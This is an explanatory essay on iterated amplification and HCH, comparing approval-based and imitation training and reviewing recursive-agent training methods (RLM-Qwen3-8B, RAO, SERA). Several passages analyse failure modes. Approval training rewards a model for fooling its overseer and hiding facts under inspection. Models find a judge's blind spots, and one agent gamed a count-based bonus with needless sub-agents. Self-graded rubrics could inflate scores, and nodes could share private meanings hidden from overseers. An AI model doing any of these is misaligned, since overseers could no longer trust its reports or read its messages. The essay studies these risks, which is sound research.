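Approval-based amplification generally leads to a different tree. The person at the top consults a model that looks for the answer a second person would rate most highly. The second person consults an earlier model, which was trained on the approval of someone consulting a still earlier one, and so on down. Trusting this tree requires predicting how every approval-seeking model in it will behave, as well as how the people will. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that the tree is trustworthy, because a model can win approval with an answer that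 doesn't deserve it. Training on approval also directly rewards a model for fooling its overseer, so the model may become more likely to hide facts when someone inspects it.

Training on a person's scores still leads to HCH if he writes down his own answer before he sees the model's, then scores the model by how close it came. A score is therefore compatible with HCH if it measures the distance from what the person would have done.

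People can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced, so a tree trained on approval might beat HCH. It might also fill up with ideas that sound convincing but are useless, and if the flaws take years to appear, the tree will look better than it is.

Imitation has safety problems too. Real models are trained on limited data, and a model that answers correctly in training might behave differently later. Hubinger therefore pairs both versions with checks in which Amp(M) inspects M for signs of deception.

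### Do the two versions come to the same thing?

William Saunders argues in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) that imitation and reward training lead to the same answer in an ideal case, where the person being imitated can use any method. That person might go through possible answers one by one, have the amplified model rate each, and keep the best. A model that imitated the person perfectly would then give the highest-rated answer, and training on the ratings leads to the same answer.

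He expected the methods to differ when this ideal isn't met. A model could learn faster from imitation if people provide good examples, and its behavior could be less surprising because it uses only methods that people have demonstrated. It could learn faster from reward if the examples are poor or it can't reproduce them exactly. He was most optimistic about the abilities of systems that combine both.

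Commenters doubted that his first method was imitation. Rohin Shah pointed out that it tries answers and scores them, as reinforcement learning does. Plain imitation would have the amplified model answer many questions and then train on those answers. Wei Dai added that the person might deliberately search only a few answers because a wider search seems unsafe, and that an imitator should copy that caution. William_S replied that developers could ask people to search less, but that this might be hard without making the system less capable.

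Wei Dai argued that if the overseer has any blind spot, the model will eventually try an answer that exploits it during a long training run. The answer scores well, so training makes it more likely, until the model gives it most of the time. William_S agreed and thought that both of his versions had this problem. He hoped that the overseer could use more compute on each answer as the number of tries grows, but admitted that someone still had to work this out.

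Christiano did not plan to rely on imitation alone. He commented under the post that when he describes iterated amplification, he usually mentions reinforcement learning as the method for training each new model.

The post also applies approval to the subquestions. One question might ask for the most useful information about the consequences of an action, and another might ask how useful a given piece of information is. Using the ratings from the second question to train answers to the first would let a system learn to split problems better than the people who taught it. William_S warned that a long series of such updates might also produce a system that behaves very differently from those people, and suggested limiting how far the updates could move it.

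### A small model that imitates a larger one

RLM-Qwen3-8B is a small model trained to imitate another model, Qwen3-Coder, rather than people. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder as the root of a recursive language model on 750 tasks about long texts, with Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. Roughly 1,000 runs passed their filter, and they turned each turn of those runs into a training example. The input was everything the root had seen so far, and the output was what Qwen3-Coder wrote next.

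The researchers dropped turns of more than about 100,000 characters, which the small model couldn't read. They also wrote a program to correct common mistakes in how Qwen3-Coder handed in its answers, and found that the corrections made the trained model much better. So RLM-Qwen3-8B imitates the edited output of a larger model. Training took only 48 hours on one Nvidia H100.

On the four long-text benchmarks described earlier, which were unrelated to the training tasks, the trained model beat the untrained Qwen3-8B in the same scaffold by a median of 28 percent. This gain is probably relative, like the others in the paper, so a score of 25 would become 32. Runs were also more than three times as fast because the model made fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues add that on three tasks it came close to GPT-5 reading the prompt directly, a modest standard since GPT-5 scored at most 44 percent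 that way.

The result shows that a small model can learn the general routine of looking through a text, splitting it up and sending out the pieces. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn good judgment by imitation, because a run that reached a partly correct answer by asking poor subquestions still passed the filter. The team also trained only the root's turns, whereas HCH uses the same imitation of Hugh at every level.

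### Reward for a correct final answer

The same team used reinforcement learning alone to train another small model, Qwen3-4B, on MRCRv2. In this task, the model must find, count and reproduce particular passages hidden in a long text, and a program can check its answers.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model as the root of a depth-1 recursive language model on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two hidden passages. The training also improved its performance on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight hidden passages. This is plausible because the scaffold keeps the text in a variable, so a text 16 times as long mainly requires more rounds of the same loop.

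The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, not on whether the root made sub-calls or how it worded them.

### One model rewarded at every node

Gandhi and colleagues, in May 2026, trained the nodes as well as the root. In their method, Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), one model acts at every node, and every node's run contributes to the training. Each node receives this reward:

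R = s + λ × (average s of its children)

Here, s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a node did its own task, and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. With λ = 0.4, a node that succeeds and has two children, one of which succeeds, gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. If it fails but both children succeed, it gets 0.4. A node with no children gets only s.

The same rule applies to the children, so a child can get a full reward in a tree whose root fails. In the Lyon example, a copy that was asked for the price of one seat and gave it would get 1 even if the root then recommended the wrong trip. This removes the incentive, described earlier, for a node to answer a different question from the one it was asked when doing so would help the final result.

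The model makes eight attempts at each task, and each attempt produces a tree. Each node is scored by its reward minus the average reward of the roots of the other seven trees. If that average is 0.5, a node with a reward of 1.2 scores +0.7 and its behaviour becomes more likely, while a node with a reward of 0 scores −0.5 and its behaviour becomes less likely. Every level of the tree gets the same total weight, since otherwise the many nodes near the bottom would outweigh the root.

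Gandhi and colleagues used a crafting game to test separate rewards for each node and equal weight for each level. The model solved 89 percent of tasks with both, 79 percent when every node received the root's reward instead, 75 percent without the weighting, and 61 percent with neither.

The main experiments used TextCraft-Synth (the crafting game), Oolong-Real (the game transcripts) and DeepDive, the same benchmarks as in the earlier comparison with a single agent.

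| | TextCraft-Synth | Oolong-Real | DeepDive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
| Who scored the sub-agents | A program | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| λ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Depth limit in training | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Single agent's score | 73% | 20.3% | 24% |
| Recursive agent's score | 96% | 32.0% | 40% |

The team used the bonus for successful children only on Oolong-Real. In the other two settings, the untrained model already delegated enough, so the team set the bonus's weight, λ, to zero. Parents there earned reward for a good subquestion only if it helped them finish their own task.

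### Longer and deeper than the training tasks

The trained agents did well on harder tasks than those they had trained on. In the crafting game, they trained only on items with recipes four to six levels deep and could delegate at most six levels down. Gandhi and colleagues then tested them on recipes seven to nine levels deep and allowed up to 12 levels of delegation. The recursive agent delegated as far as ten levels down on these recipes, which were the hard tasks in the earlier comparison, where it far outscored the single agent.

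The Oolong-Real training texts had at most about 60,000 tokens. On texts that averaged 175,000 tokens, the recursive agent scored 24.9 percent and the single agent 12.9 percent. The recursive agent's overall score of 32.0 percent is not far below the 37 percent that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, both much larger models, scored in an earlier study.

The agents also learned to use different depths for different tasks. Nearly all successful runs on Oolong-Real had one level of sub-agents, each reading one piece of the transcript. On DeepDive, the recursive agent's average depth was 2.9 on questions that the single agent also solved, and 4, the limit, on questions that only the recursive agent solved. On an easier task, finding one email that answers a question, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

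Ten levels is deeper than most of the trees described so far, but the crafting game makes such depth easy because the recipes already state how each item divides into parts, and every subtask is a smaller version of the task above it. Gandhi and colleagues note that their experiments mostly have this form, and that real tasks often need subtasks of quite different kinds. The nodes also aren't fully isolated, since sub-agents share the parent's inventory and can immediately use parts that the others make. Nor did the agents have to think of delegating themselves, because the instructions "highly recommended" it.

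The team gave the single agent extra attempts on every benchmark except DeepDive. In the crafting game, they gave it up to 25 tries at each task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded. Its success rate levelled off at 87 percent, compared with 96 percent for the recursive agent. On the hard tasks, it reached 48 percent, while the recursive agent reached 88 percent in about half as many steps. On Oolong-Real, the best of 25 attempts averaged 29.1 percent and took 197 steps, while one recursive run averaged 32.0 percent in 60 steps. So on these tasks the gain came from more than extra computation.

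The Oolong-Real comparison is still less clear than it looks because the training service limited the model to 32,000 tokens. That was too few to read any of the transcripts, so the single agent learned to search them with text patterns. With a larger window, it might have learned to read them.

### Criteria written before the work starts

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that RAO's pass-or-fail scores can't distinguish good work from work that barely passes, that having a judge score every node is expensive, and that the scores don't show whether a subtask was worth setting. Their method, SERA, has the model write its own marking criteria.

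When a parent delegates a subtask, it also writes a rubric, a short list of criteria with weights that sum to 1. The rubric is fixed once the child starts, so the parent can't adjust it to suit what the child did. When the child finishes, a separate run of the same model decides whether the child completed the subtask at all. If not, the child's reward is 0. Otherwise, the scorer marks each criterion from 0 to 1, and the reward is the weighted total.

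Suppose the root in Lyon delegates the question about the train and writes three criteria: the answer gives the total for four people (weight 0.5), names the date of travel (0.2), and states whether seats are available (0.3). A child that quotes €150 for one seat, with a date and availability, scores 0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. But a root that omitted the number of travellers from the question would probably omit it from the rubric too, and the same answer would then get full marks.

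An untrained model writes criteria that may have little to do with success. To train it, Lyu and colleagues copy the state of the game at the moment of delegation and have the model attempt the same subtask eight times. A program or an outside model then labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the rubric has to score the successes higher than the failures. For a success with rubric score a and a failure with score b, the penalty is:

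max(0, δ − a + b)

The margin δ is the minimum gap the rubric should leave between the scores of a successful attempt and a failed one. If δ is 0.2, a success that scores 0.6 and a failure that scores 0.5 give a penalty of 0.1. If the failure scores 0.3, there is no penalty. Training skips the eight attempts if all succeed or all fail, because the comparison needs both a success and a failure.

A separate reward covers the choice of subtasks. A node that delegates nothing is a leaf. If the root task succeeds, each delegation earns the fraction of the tree's leaves it leads to; otherwise it earns nothing. The Lyon tree has five leaves: fuel, tolls, hotel, train and plane. If the root recommends the right trip, delegating the question about driving earns 3/5 and delegating the one about the train earns 1/5.

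This treats all leaves as equally important, which Lyu and colleagues list as a limitation. It could also reward needless splitting. If the copy working on fuel had asked three subquestions of its own, the share for driving would have risen to 5/7, even if those subquestions added nothing.

Training alternates among the three rewards. Of every 20 updates to the model, 16 train it to carry out tasks, two train its delegation, and two train its rubrics.

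### Why the rubrics need an outside check

The same model writes the rubrics and does the work. Lyu and colleagues argue that if they rewarded a rubric for the success of the whole task, the model could learn to write criteria that its own work easily meets, and to do work that suits those criteria. Scores would then rise without the work improving. To avoid this, they train the rubrics on outside labels, which they use for nothing else.

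The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, since none of their experiments rewards rubrics for the success of the whole task. In the nearest test, they added a reward, computed without outside labels, for rubrics that give widely different scores to different attempts, and success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8 to 65.8 percent. This shows that a badly chosen training signal for rubrics can lower performance, but not that the solver and the grader inflate scores together.

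The outside check also doesn't fully solve the problem. Between rubric updates, the model trains on scores it gives itself. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores could drift away from real success, especially where outside labels are rare or unreliable.

### What the rubrics added

Lyu and colleagues used the same 4-billion-parameter model as the crafting experiments above, on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a game in which several agents cook dishes in a shared kitchen, so an agent that takes the only knife leaves the others without one. A program checks whether the whole meal is ready, but no program can check the subtasks, so an outside model labels them.

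| Method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no training | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Recursive agent, no training | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Best single agent after training | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| RAO, with rubric training but pass-or-fail rewards | 72.5% | 45.6% |
| Rubric scores as rewards, rubrics untrained | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rubric scores as rewards, rubrics trained | 74.8% | 60.3% |
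| Full SERA, with the reward for delegation | 74.3% | 65.1% |

RAO's 68.9 percent isn't comparable with the 96 percent that Gandhi and colleagues reported, because RAO's test included harder recipes and allowed only three levels of delegation.

Trained rubrics helped most clearly on TextWorld-Sync, where they raised success by about 9 points over untrained ones. The reward for delegation added another 5 points there, nearly all on the harder tasks, but slightly lowered the score on TextCraft-Synth. The 5-point gain is less certain because the full method's average varied by about 3.5 points between its three training runs. Training the rubrics without using their scores as rewards made the agent worse than plain RAO on TextWorld-Sync.

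On TextCraft-Synth, the small model's own trained rubrics worked about as well as rubrics that Kimi, a much larger model, wrote and applied. Kimi's rubrics gave 73.1 percent and one general rubric for all subtasks gave 67.8 percent, so writing criteria for each subtask helped.

Self-scoring also required fewer calls to an outside judge during training on TextWorld-Sync, about 36,000 compared with 148,000 for RAO, but training took 24 hours instead of 13.

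After training, Lyu and colleagues had the agent make two attempts at each node and keep the one with the higher rubric score. This is the kind of search used in Tree of Thoughts, applied within a tree of subtasks. The success rate on TextWorld-Sync rose from 65.1 to 67.5 percent, which is within the variation between runs. The same selection did not improve the untrained model's results.

All of these results come from one small model and two synthetic games, and it is not yet known whether they hold for larger models and real work.

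### How training moves a node away from Hugh

Hugh asks a subquestion because he thinks the answer will help him, while a node trained by reward asks it because similar subquestions came before high scores. Useful subquestions usually raise the score, so both reasons often lead to the same subquestions. When they don't, training reinforces the subquestions that score higher, even if they are less useful.

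Gandhi and colleagues tried giving an agent a bonus for the number of its sub-agents that succeeded, instead of the proportion. The agent learned to launch many sub-agents on easy subtasks that it didn't need. The number of sub-agents and the time for each training step grew out of control, and the success rate collapsed after 40 steps. None of this happened in the same test when the bonus was based on the proportion.

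The team found this failure quickly because it was expensive and lowered the success rate. The proportion also has a weakness, because a parent with two trivial subquestions gets the same bonus as one with two useful ones. The team saw no sign that parents preferred easy questions, but a mild preference would be hard to notice.

The messages between nodes might also stop meaning what they appear to mean. The same network writes and reads each question, so the two runs could come to share a private meaning for a phrase without lowering the reward. The effect would be the same as with the train copy described earlier, which learns to quote four fares when asked about one. Hubinger mentions the related possibility that a model which plans ahead might simplify its answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict.

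Gandhi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues report success rates, costs and tree shapes, but not whether a person could understand the messages, so neither study has measurements to support this part of the argument. Some features of their set-ups probably limit the drift. In the crafting game, a subtask is a list of items and amounts, and a program checks whether the child made them, which leaves little room for private meanings. On Oolong-Real and DeepDive, the subtasks are free text, but GPT-5-mini judges whether the child did what it was asked. It would often score the child wrongly if it misread the request, so the requests have to stay clear enough for an outside model to follow. Replies are less constrained, because the parent may ask for them in any form its code can use.

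One could test readability by giving the subtasks from a trained tree to people, or to a model that had no part in the training, and comparing their answers with those of the trained children. If the answers agreed, the words would still mean roughly what they appear to mean. If the outsiders did much worse than the trained children on requests that looked simple, the requests would contain information beyond their plain meaning.

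A node trained on success answers as a successful agent would. For a crafting recipe or a count of dice rolls in a transcript, Hugh would want the same answer. But if the family asks whether the trip is worth the money, success means whatever the judge accepts, and a model trained for long enough may find the judge's blind spots, as Wei Dai feared. The gains reported on TextWorld-Sync and Oolong-Real, at least, don't depend on fooling a judge, because fixed rules score the final answers there, and a child that fools a judge doesn't make the root's answer correct.

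### Is node-level judging a form of approval?

A defender of these methods could point out that Christiano's plan relies mostly on the overseers' approval, not on imitation alone. A judge that scores every node similarly rewards each small piece of work on its merits, so a correct final answer isn't enough to earn a node its reward.

The resemblance doesn't extend to the overseer. In Christiano's plan, the overseer is a person who has help from copies of the latest model and so stays ahead of the model being judged. GPT-5-mini stays fixed while the agents train, and it judges whether the subtask succeeded, not whether a careful person would have gone about it that way. SERA comes closer in one respect, since its scorer improves along with the model it scores, but the scorer is that same model, with no person involved and no advantage over the node it judges.

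According to Hubinger's analysis, even proper approval-based amplification doesn't lead to HCH in general. So the reply supports the claim that judging each node is better than rewarding only the final answer, but not that the resulting tree approximates Hugh.

### Would an untrained tree be closer?

One option is to add the scaffold without training the model further. The criteria for an approximation imply that a model that has mainly learned to predict human writing is closer to imitating people than one trained on rewards. But delegation without training helped little in these games. It raised the small model's success by 3 to 4 points, and a trained single agent did better in both games. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn when to delegate, what to ask and how to use the answers.

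Their experiments don't show that it has to learn this from rewards, because they didn't include a model trained by imitation. RLM-Qwen3-8B improved by imitation alone, though on different tasks and with a larger model as its teacher. The teacher could also have been a person, as it was at first for OpenAI's book summariser.

The exception in Hubinger's analysis suggests how a developer could train on rewards and still aim at HCH. At each node, a person would write subquestions and an answer before seeing the model's, and the reward would depend on how closely the model's matched them. Neither RAO nor SERA trains nodes this way. It would be expensive, since OpenAI's labelers took more than three times as long to write a summary as to compare two.
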